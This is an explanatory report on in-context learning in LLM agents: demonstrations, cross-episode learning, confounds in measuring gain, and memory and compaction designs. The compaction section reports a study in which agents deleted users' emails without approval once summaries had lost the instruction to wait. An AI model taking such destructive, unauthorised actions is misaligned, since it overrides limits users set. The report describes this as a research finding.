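# Can large language models learn in context from interaction, and not only from examples?

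## How does learning by interaction differ from learning from examples in a prompt?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training on a very large body of text sets these weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Anything else that shapes an answer has to come from the text the model is given. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and this space, measured in tokens, is its context window.

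A model's weights are fixed in ordinary use, so its behaviour can change only if the text in its context window changes. Researchers call such a change in-context learning. In its best-known form, a person puts worked examples in the prompt. But many models now also run commands, play games and query databases, and read the results. Whether a model can use those results to do better on later attempts is a separate question from whether it can pick up a pattern from examples.

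### Learning from demonstrations

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave in-context learning its name and introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. At the time, researchers usually adapted a model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which changes the weights through further training and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged and put demonstrations in the prompt. For translation, a prompt might contain several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and end with an untranslated English sentence. The model then predicted what came next. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens usually had room for between 10 and 100 demonstrations.

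"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), and with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt (few-shot). GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. On a toy task, removing stray symbols from a word, performance rose with the number of demonstrations, and more steeply in larger models.

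It is less clear what the demonstrations do. Brown and colleagues intended their terms to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from training. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, lean towards recognition. In their account, the examples activate the right part of the knowledge already stored in the weights. The quiz result fits that reading, because a few dozen questions with their answers are unlikely to contain the answers to other questions. The seven-point gain presumably came from showing GPT-3 what sort of answer to give.

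### From a model to an agent

On its own, a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, which turns a prompt p into an answer a and retains neither. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each new one.

The same device turns a model into an agent, which acts on an environment and reads the results in a loop. Engineers call everything around the model the harness: the instructions, the tools, any memory files and the code that controls the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and queries the model, which either produces a final message or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After each tool call, the harness appends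 the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools.

Each new prompt in this loop normally begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged. This growing transcript is the agent's only memory of what it has just done, and a long enough run can fill the context window. *ReAct* (2022), an early prompting method of this type, had models alternate between thoughts and actions. An action, such as a move in a text game, returns an observation from the environment, while a thought is text that doesn't change the environment and so returns no observation.

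The rest of this report uses three terms from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a fresh start to its end. A trajectory is the record of the observations, actions and rewards in one episode. A reward is a number that scores an action or an episode, such as points in a game or the share of a program's tests that pass.

### Four demands of increasing difficulty

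People use "in-context learning" for abilities that differ considerably in difficulty, and a model's success at an easier one does not show that it has a harder one.

Learning from demonstrations is the least demanding form of in-context learning. Someone else has solved the cases and chosen which ones to show, so the model only has to apply the pattern to a new case. The GPT-3 results are an example of this form.

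Adapting within one episode is harder than learning from examples because the model has no solved cases to work from. For example, a coding agent runs the tests, reads an error message and edits a different file. The evidence it needs is in the transcript of the current attempt, but agents often fail to use it. According to *No Time Like the Present* (2026), this problem gets worse in longer episodes, where agents return to states they have already explored, repeat failed actions, or explore so slowly that they stop making progress.

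An agent can also improve over repeated episodes of the same task, with the environment reset after each attempt. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, give the example of an agent that fails to open a locked door. It may discover that it needs a key, which it can fetch first on the next attempt. The failed episode is useful only if something learned from it reaches the next one, and by default nothing does. *SLEA-RL* (2026) describes current agents as working in isolation, unable to learn from successes or failures in earlier episodes.

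An agent that repeats a task can also get stuck on actions that already earn points. It may find the key and open the first door in every attempt, collect the same points each time, and never get any further. Its record then consists of actions that earned points, even though it has stopped improving. Sun and colleagues designed their method, EARN, to address this problem. They tested it in sessions of up to 70 episodes of the same text adventure and judged it by its average score over the last four episodes.

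The hardest demand is to improve over a series of different tasks. The agent can't replay an earlier solution, so what it carries over has to be more general, such as how a codebase is organised or what the columns of a database mean. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Memory Learning*, made an early attempt at this with an invented classification problem. Each case described a creature by ten features, two of which determined which of four labels was correct. The agent guessed a label, learned only whether the guess was right, and periodically revised its written notes about the creatures. Over successive revisions, accuracy climbed with GPT-3.5-turbo and the largest Llama 2 model, but rose and then fell with the smallest Llama 2 model. Given four demonstrations in the prompt instead, one for each label, the largest Llama 2 model did only slightly better than random guessing. But the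 note-taking agents worked through 320 cases between revisions, so the difference may reflect the amount of data more than where the data came from.

More recently, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 109 realistic tasks, grouped into four streams of related tasks. One stream consisted of 22 issues from a single software repository, and another of 44 faulty queries to a single database. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, and received no demonstrations or teaching from a stronger model. Each task was scored on attempts the agent made before it had any experience of that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. Keeping past attempts in the context window raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4% with the weights unchanged. The higher figure is for the best of four rules for choosing which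 attempts to keep. A rule picked in advance might have done somewhat worse, but the gain is still large for a small model.

### The protocol for repeated episodes

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, state the repeated-episode case exactly. They treat a task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which actions have consequences over time. It has six parts:

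- S, the set of states, meaning the situations the environment can be in
- A, the set of actions open to the agent
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition rule, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- ρ, the probabilities of the different starting states
- H, the largest number of steps in an episode

The transition rule is "Markov", meaning that the next state depends on the present state and the action, not on how the environment reached the present state.

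The agent plays T episodes of one such task. At the start of each episode the environment resets to a starting state drawn from ρ, while P and r stay exactly as they were. At every step the agent picks an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and all of this goes into the history. At step t of episode e, the history is

h = (τ₁, τ₂, …, τₑ₋₁, s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, sₜ)

where τ₁ to τₑ₋₁ are the complete trajectories of the earlier episodes and the rest is the current episode so far. The agent draws its next action from πθ(a | h), the probability that a model with weights θ gives to action a after reading h. The environment resets between episodes, but the history does not. If the harness wiped the history as well, every episode would be a first attempt.

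In ordinary reinforcement learning, experience changes the model's weights, θ. Here θ stays fixed, and the agent can act differently in the fifth episode than in the first only because the history, h, is longer. Lin and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm for this setting is simply a rule that turns histories into probabilities over actions. A fixed set of weights can therefore contain a learning algorithm, just as a fixed computer program can. When a model improves this way from its own scored attempts, researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning.

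Real tasks depart from the scheme because the agent often cannot see the full state, and keeping every trajectory is not always practical. In one of Lin and colleagues' test tasks, the agent crosses a maze without a map and sees only its immediate surroundings. Lin and colleagues also stopped at three episodes per task so that the complete history would fit into 32,768 tokens. Sun and colleagues use a looser version of the scheme, in which a memory updated after each episode replaces the full history.

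### One machine, learned two ways

An imaginary machine has four levers, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Exactly one lever pays at a time. Pulling it yields a coin, and then the next lever to the right becomes the one that pays, with lever 1 following lever 4. Pulling any other lever yields nothing and changes nothing. In the protocol's terms, the state is which lever pays, and the agent cannot see it. The actions are the four pulls, and the reward is 1 for a coin and 0 otherwise. Each lever is equally likely to be the first that pays, and an episode lasts ten pulls.

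Suppose first that the prompt contains five solved cases, each giving the lever that produced the last reward and the lever that produces the next one: 1 then 2, 2 then 3, 4 then 1, 2 then 3, 1 then 2. The model has to complete a sixth case, in which lever 3 produced the last reward. The answer is 4. No solved case starts from lever 3, so the model cannot copy the answer and has to extend the pattern, which the solved cases show clearly.

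Now remove the solved cases and let an agent pull the levers. It knows that there are four of them and that coins are good. The paying lever happens to start at 3, and the first episode might go like this:

| Pull | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

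The agent finds that lever 3 pays, pulls it twice more and gets nothing, then searches again and finds lever 4. These two wins fit several rules. The paying lever might go round in a circle, or it might turn back at the end of the row. The agent pulls lever 1 next to test between these two, and the coin it gets favours the circle.

The agent earns four coins in the episode. When the machine resets, the paying lever starts in an unknown position, but the rule is the same. An agent that has worked out the rule and still has the transcript misses at most three times before finding the paying lever, then wins every remaining pull. It earns at least seven coins, and 8.5 on average. An agent without the transcript has to work out the rule again.

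Both learners could end up with the same rule, but the agent had three difficulties that the reader of solved cases did not.

**The agent chooses its own data.** Whoever wrote the five cases knew the rule and picked cases that showed it. In the episode, the agent's own pulls determined what the transcript would contain. Suppose it had stayed with lever 3 after the first coin, which would have seemed sensible because no other lever had ever paid. The paying lever moves only after a win, so it would have stayed at 4 for the rest of the episode, and the agent would have collected seven more zeros. Neither a larger context window nor a cleverer reader could find the paying lever from that transcript, because the agent never gathered the evidence. To get it, the agent has to try levers that have paid nothing so far. Acting to obtain information, even when that reduces immediate reward, is called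 exploration. An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with acting optimally from the start.

**Feedback covers only the action taken.** A solved example shows which of the four levers is right, whereas a failed pull rules out only one. In the episode above, the agent needed five pulls, the fourth to the eighth, to discover that lever 4 pays after a win on lever 3, which a single line of demonstration could have shown it. If the correct lever paid only nine times in ten, a failed pull would not rule out even one lever for certain. Agents that work in language often get more than a number. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, the feedback included text, such as how many tests had passed, and an error message can point quite directly at a mistake. But this feedback still concerns the attempt the agent made, and the agent has to work out what a correct attempt would look like.

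**A late result may depend on much earlier actions.** The coin at pull 8 came from lever 4, but lever 4 was paying only because of the win at pull 3. An agent that credits only its latest action will conclude that lever 4 is a good lever, which stops being true once the agent has won there. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem: how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it.

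One common answer is to spread credit backwards in time. Part of Sun and colleagues' method works along these lines. In its simplest form, each action receives the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, and each reward shrinks by a factor γ for every step of delay:

Cₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

In the lever episode, with γ set to 0.9 for illustration, the formula gives 2.60 to pull 3, which made the later wins possible. It gives 2.44 to pull 7, a miss on lever 2 that only ruled out a lever. Pull 7 scores almost as high because it came just before a run of coins. A language model that reads the transcript does not have to use such a formula. It could reason out why lever 4 began to produce coins, but it would have to do so without a label marking pull 3 as the one that mattered.

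Longer tasks make this worse. Picking up a key may score nothing, even though the agent needs it to open the door that does score. Sun and colleagues therefore also give credit to a whole run of actions leading up to a rise in the score, with the largest share going to the last. *SLEA-RL* notes that most tasks with many steps give a reward only for the final outcome, which can leave dozens of steps with no signal of their own. If the lever machine worked like that, the agent would pull ten levers before receiving four coins all at once, and it could learn very little about any single pull from that episode. It would have to compare episodes, such as one where ten pulls brought four coins and another where ten brought one, and it could do that only if both records were still in its context window.

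## How can learning be told apart from skill the model already had?

Learning is easy to recognise on the lever machine because the machine is invented, so no agent could know its rule beforehand, and because the rule never changes. It is harder to recognise in most real tasks, where an agent may do well because it met the task in training, because the later tasks happened to be easier, or because it had several chances to get lucky. Any of these can produce a high score, or even a rising one, in an agent that learns nothing.

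### Knowledge from training

Developers train language models on text that includes walkthroughs of old games, solutions to programming exercises and discussions of benchmarks. Researchers call a test contaminated if its material is in a model's training data. Contamination can raise the score on a first attempt. It can also make scores rise over several attempts, which is harder to notice. An agent may need an episode or two to recognise the game, and can then draw on what it already knew. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of newly written text games, points out that improvement on a familiar task does not show whether the agent learned a rule or recalled one from training.

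Keeping the test questions secret does not fully solve the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives evidence from the Foundation's two earlier sets of puzzles, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Models receive these grids as integers. When Gemini 3 Deep Think was tested with a prompt that mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours that the integers stand for, its reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. Models could not have memorised the official test puzzles, which were private. The Foundation believes that they had trained on so many similar puzzles, perhaps millions of generated ones, that they had little left to work out in the private ones. It concludes that private tests need to differ in kind from the public examples.

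Contamination matters more in some cases than in others. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, think many leading models had probably been exposed to some of the text adventures in their test suite, yet no agent reached 15% on the games written for human players. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) reports a direct check for memorisation on 11 games of this type, in which GPT-4.1-mini had to give routes between locations without being shown any play. It answered under 20% of the questions correctly for every game, and 10.9% for the famous Zork I. The model had evidently not memorised the maps, although it might still have known some of the puzzles.

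### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A score that rises over a series of different tasks may only reflect the order of the tasks. Suppose an agent solves 30% of hard tasks and 70% of easy ones. If the hard tasks come first, its success rate rises from 30% to 70% with no change in its ability. If the easy tasks come first, its score could fall even though it is learning.

Researchers can shuffle the tasks and run the series again. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports results for two memory methods on web-browsing tasks in three orders, with three runs per order. Researchers need to repeat the whole series, not just a single task with the same memory, because an agent's result on one task depends on what it stored in memory during earlier tasks.

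### Luck over repeated tries

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same agent can fail a task and then solve it on the next try. Imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and learns nothing. The probability that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It therefore succeeds at least once in five tries with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. Over many such tasks, the share solved so far would go from 20% after one try to 36%, 49%, 59% and 67%. On a graph, this looks just like a learning curve.

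*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect in real coding agents by running each agent ten times on 500 software issues, with no information passed between runs. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the issues in a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. If the agent had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every issue, it would have solved 88% in five attempts. The real figure is lower because the agent solved some issues nearly every time and others almost never.

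Luck also misleads researchers who look only at the tasks an agent failed at first. According to *PotARCin* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 185 ARC puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. In the second run, it solved 42 puzzles it had failed in the first and failed 39 it had solved. If it had carried notes from the first run to the second, the 42 new solutions might have looked like learning.

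### Measuring the change

The most direct remedy is to compare the agent with a copy of itself that has no past. A stateless control is the same agent run on the same tasks with everything from earlier episodes erased. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark built from long series of related tasks, define an agent's gain on task t as

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(stateless)

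and add up these differences over the series. If a task is easy for the agent, both rewards are higher and the difference stays about the same. The subtraction also removes the skill that the agent brought with it.

An agent that already does well has less room to improve, and different tasks use different scales. Asawa and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the agent's stateless reward and the maximum:

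normalised gain = (R − R₀) / (Rₘₐₓ − R₀)

R is the average reward with experience, R₀ the average reward in the stateless control, and Rₘₐₓ the highest average reward possible. Suppose an agent earns 0.60 with experience and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1.0. It gains 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is one third.

A stronger agent can be a weaker learner, as in this invented case:

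| Agent | Reward without experience | Reward with experience | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Agent A is the better choice for someone who needs the work done today, but almost all of its score comes from skill it had at the start. Real agents also differ in this way, though less sharply. In Li and colleagues' games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most.

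A large gain can also come from a very poor starting point. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, which concerned epidemiological studies, the system with the largest gain had the lowest reward of all twelve systems with experience, and an even lower reward without it. Gain is therefore informative only alongside the reward.

Other measures use only the agent's own sequence of scores. Learning gain, despite its similar name, involves no control. Li and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the average of the first k scores from the average of the last k:

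learning gain = (yₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + yₜ)/k − (y₁ + … + yₖ)/k

Here t is the number of episodes, and k is 3 or half the number of episodes rounded down, whichever is smaller. Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores. With i as the episode number, and bars marking averages, it is

learning slope = Σ(i − ī)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(i − ī)²

For scores of 20, 35, 30, 45 and 50, k is 2. The learning gain is 47.5 − 27.5 = 20 points, and the learning slope is 7 points per episode.

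Both measures give higher scores to steady improvement than to fast learning. An agent that scores 20 in its first episode and 80 in each of the next four has a learning gain of 30 and a slope of 12. An agent that climbs evenly through 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 has a learning gain of 45 and a slope of 15, although it took three episodes longer to reach 80. The average score ranks the two more sensibly, with 68 for the fast learner and 50 for the steady one.

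Neither measure subtracts a control, so it helps to calculate both for an agent that cannot learn across episodes. Li and colleagues did this with three models by erasing the record after every episode. The learning slopes ranged from −1.08 to 0.42 points per episode, and the learning gains from −5.1 to 0.3 points. These ranges show roughly how far chance and changes in difficulty alone can move the measures from zero.

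### What each safeguard rules out

Testing a model on hidden rules makes it harder for the model to succeed using only knowledge from training. In one of Li and colleagues' games, a character wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. A counterintuitive rule like this is a stricter test than a merely new one, because an agent that relies on common sense will guess wrong. Asawa and colleagues disguised the table and column names of a database and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. Even a model that knows a great deal about databases would have to discover these conventions.

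*ARC-AGI-3*, which presents a set of games without instructions, also checks that the games differ from one another. It treats two games as probably too alike if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. To rule out winning by accident, it lets random players take up to a million steps and requires that they beat no level after the introductory one.

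This protection weakens once a game is public. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes experiments on 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, some of which used models released after the games. The experimenters withheld the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still have recognised a game from how it looked or how it responded to actions. The paper therefore treats the near-perfect scores in its follow-up as results for the public games only.

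A stateless control, a copy of the agent that keeps nothing from earlier episodes, accounts for existing skill and unequal difficulty, but it can miss contamination. If earlier episodes help the agent recognise a game it met in training, the stateless copy lacks that help, and the difference between their scores is counted as gain even though the agent recalled the game rather than learned it. A benchmark therefore needs hidden rules as well as a stateless control.

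A resampling baseline controls for luck over repeated tries. The agent without memory gets as many attempts as the agent with memory, and each gets credit for a task if any attempt succeeds. Without this baseline, a study can mistake the benefit of extra tries for learning. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion weights 378 short programming tasks, and it solved 56.6% at the first attempt. Verma then allowed up to eight retries, each time showing the model its failed program and the test output. Success rose to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. But when the model received only the original question again, up to eight times, it solved 74.9%, so seeing its own failures lowered its success rate by 6.1 points. The gap shrank as models improved, and with 7 billion weights there was no statistically significant difference between the two conditions.

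The baseline matters for more capable agents too. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts at website tasks. Every method continued from the same first attempt, so none could benefit from a luckier start. Reflexion, in which the agent writes a note about each failure and reads it before trying again, beat retrying without memory in four of six combinations of model and environment and did worse in the other two. In a simulated online shop, Reflexion raised GPT-5.4 nano's success from 39% to 55%, but GLM-4.7-FlashX's success fell from 50% to 46%, a difference of only four tasks in a hundred.

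Beating the resampling baseline shows that something in the context window helped, but not what. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that a model shown its earlier attempts still beat resampling when the rewards attached to them were false.

New instances with the same underlying rule test whether an agent has learned more than a sequence of moves. The lever machine already provides this test because its starting lever changes, so replaying an earlier run of wins will usually fail. In one of Li and colleagues' games, the agent chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. "Serve the first dish" may work once, but only knowledge of the king's tastes carries over to new menus. The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. When the same instances repeated, Claude Sonnet 5 had a steeper learning slope than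 Claude Opus 5 (4.90 against 4.10). When the instances changed, Opus 5 had the steeper slope (3.51 against 2.23).

### Why the numbers remain uncertain

Gain is the difference between two noisy scores, so it is noisier than either. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, an agent's success rate over 500 issues typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, so an apparent gain of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

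Experiments on learning often have much less data. Li and colleagues used five or ten episodes per game and three independent trials. Asawa and colleagues generally ran each system five times with experience but ran its stateless control only once. Their standard errors for gain are the same as those for reward, so these errors leave out the noise in the control. Even so, some are large. In a poker task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had a gain of 23.2 with a standard error of 19.5. Cost is one reason for the small samples. According to *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, testing every task three times within each of three runs costs nine times as much as a standard evaluation.

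Scores near the maximum cause a different problem. An agent that scores 0.95 without experience can gain at most 0.05. Dividing its gain by the largest possible gain adjusts for this limit but magnifies noise. A chance difference of 0.02 becomes a normalised gain of 0.40 for this agent, but only about 0.03 for an agent that starts at 0.40.

Normalised gain comes from physics teaching, where Richard Hake popularised it in 1998, and education researchers still disagree about whether it is fair. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) used the test scores of 4,551 students to compare it with Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the spread of the scores. The paper concluded that normalised gain favours groups with high starting scores. Under its formula, a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 counts as 0.17, while a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as 0.50.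 This extra weight may be reasonable if the last mistakes are the hardest to remove, but the formula applies it to every task. The paper also cites earlier work that found a bias in the opposite direction.

The maximum may be uncertain. On the lever machine, ten pulls could yield ten coins, but even an agent that knows the rule averages only 8.5, because it has to find the starting lever. If an agent improves from 4 coins to 8.5, its normalised gain is 0.75 with a maximum of 10 and 1.0 with a maximum of 8.5. For complicated games, the best achievable score may be unknown. Li and colleagues express every score as a percentage of a reference score. They had to estimate that reference for four of their 20 games, and those four make up a third of the weight in the overall results. An estimate that is too high shrinks every agent's score and improvement on that game by the same factor, so the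 overall ranking of agents may change even though their ranking on that game doesn't.

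## How can experience be carried from one episode to the next?

By itself, a model carries nothing over from one episode to the next. As it processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for every token, which make up its working state. A provider may store these values for a while to avoid processing the same text twice, but the model could recompute them from the text, and the provider eventually deletes them. When a session ends, the weights are unchanged and the working state is gone. A transcript saved on disk has no effect until the harness puts some of it into a later prompt.

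Anything the agent learns therefore has to survive in the harness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, write this as

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, Hₜ)

Here cₜ is the current harness, Hₜ is the record of tasks, attempts and rewards so far, and f is the procedure that produces the next harness from them. f can be as simple as appending the latest transcript to a file, or as elaborate as having a second agent rewrite the program that runs the first agent.

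### The cost of keeping everything

Suppose that each episode adds 20,000 tokens and the harness keeps them all. A window of one million tokens, the size that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have, holds 50 episodes. The cost becomes a problem well before the window is full. If the model reads the whole history once per episode, including the current episode, it reads 20,000 tokens in the first, 40,000 in the second and a million in the fiftieth. The total is

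20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 20,000 × 1,275 = 25.5 million tokens

An agent without memory would read one million tokens. For the agent with memory, the total grows with the square of the number of episodes, so doubling the episodes roughly quadruples the tokens. Real agents also query the model many times per episode. At 20 queries per episode, the prompts would add up to about 500 million tokens, although providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed.

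The price and speed of processing long prompts vary between providers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that Anthropic charged the same rate per token across the million-token window of Opus 4.6. Google charged more for prompts above 200,000 tokens with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens with GPT-5.4. In the standard design, every token attends to all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. The research group Epoch AI found that processing time rose almost linearly with prompt length for Anthropic's Sonnet model, but faster than linearly for the GPT models it tested.

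### How well models use a long context

A history that fits in the context window may still be hard for the model to use. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025) and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *Slipstream* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% even though all the relevant information was still present.

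How much performance falls on longer inputs depends on what the model has to do with the text. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the average drop comes from models with smaller context windows, because the test cut the middle out of any input that did not fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a million-token window, but its score for retrieving specific passages still fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for in-context learning stayed at 98.3.

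That second result is less encouraging for agents because the in-context learning test uses demonstrations. When hundreds of demonstrations show the same pattern, a model can overlook many of them and still find the pattern, but an agent's history may contain the crucial observation only once.

Retrieval has since improved. OpenAI's eight-needle test requires a model to pick out one of eight very similar passages in a long conversation. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. *ATLAS* used the same kind of test for retrieval, so the weakness it found in early-2026 models has largely disappeared in at least one newer model.

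A learner has to do more than find a passage, however. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and other strong models did well on its easier tasks at 128,000 tokens, but scored much lower on harder tasks of the same length. Working out a hidden rule from 50 episodes is probably closer to these harder tasks, since the agent has to compare many observations, none of which contains the answer.

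### What automatic compaction loses

When a session nears the limit of the context window, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, discard the history and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. It allows a session to go on indefinitely, but the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear which details later steps will require.

Compaction often does little harm to an agent's performance on the task itself. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) forced agents to compact at different points during long programming and research tasks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But on a test of reproducing research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when it compacted at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000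 and above. Salle and colleagues think compaction does little harm on these tasks because the goal is fixed and the agent saves its work in files it can reread.

Summaries are worse at preserving information that exists only in the conversation. In one task, the prompt contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the harness had asked for a summary that kept constraints. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a dropped rule did not come back. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A lesson such as "this command hangs, so don't run it" resembles the instructions lost most often, because it may leave no trace in the finished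 files.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that such a loss can lead an agent to act against its instructions. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 afterwards. Across their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of constraints of this kind, compared with 81% in Salle and colleagues' real sessions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly used open-weight models to write the summaries, and planted most of the constraints in long, sometimes unrelated conversations, so the best current agents probably keep more than 17%. They propose storing constraints in a separate list and attaching it to every summary, which kept over 90% of them.

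Compaction can also remove what the agent has just discovered. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), summaries compress the newest findings as heavily as everything else, so agents spend time and tokens rediscovering them. A larger context window only delays this problem. The alternative is to decide in advance what to store and when to read it.

### Raw history

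In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) describe memory systems as a cycle of three steps. The agent searches its memory for entries relevant to the new task, combines them with the task into a prompt, and updates the memory after its attempt. They also distinguish recalling a fact from reusing experience. For example, an agent that remembers how it solved a quadratic equation can apply the method to the next one, whereas remembering only the two solutions would not help.

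With raw history, the harness copies complete trajectories into memory without a model interpreting them. It can then show the agent all of them or only a few. Wei and colleagues' ExpRAG stores each task with the agent's attempt and the feedback, then retrieves the k entries most similar to the new task. The agent sees these entries much like demonstrations, except that they record its own attempts, some of which may have failed.

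Raw history preserves details that may later prove important, but the agent has to find the lesson again among page contents, error messages and dead ends every time it reads the history. Access to the history is not always enough, either. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file at each compaction and told the agent where to find it, no model did better than with the summary alone.

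### Written reflections

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of the record with short notes. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model reads the trajectory and the score and writes notes on what went wrong and what to do differently. The evaluator can be a test, a hand-written rule or another call to a language model. In a simulated household, for example, one rule triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions.

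The actor reads the notes throughout its next attempt at the same task. To save space, the harness keeps only the latest one to three notes, so an early insight disappears unless a later note repeats it.

A reflection turns a bare "failed" into advice, but the advice can be wrong. The self-reflection model has to work out which step caused the failure by reading the attempt (the credit-assignment problem), and it may pick the wrong one. If the evaluator is another language model, it may also pass a failed attempt, and the agent then never reflects on that failure. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model can evaluate itself and has no guarantee of success.

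### Lessons retrieved by similarity

Reflexion's notes concern one task, while *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons meant for other tasks. It was developed for web browsing and software repair. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. After every task, a language model judges from the trajectory whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. A model then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and the harness adds them to the store.

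Before the next task, the harness converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and looks for stored experiences with similar embeddings. It adds the lessons from those experiences to the agent's instructions. The agent reads only a small part of the store, so the prompt can stay short while the store grows.

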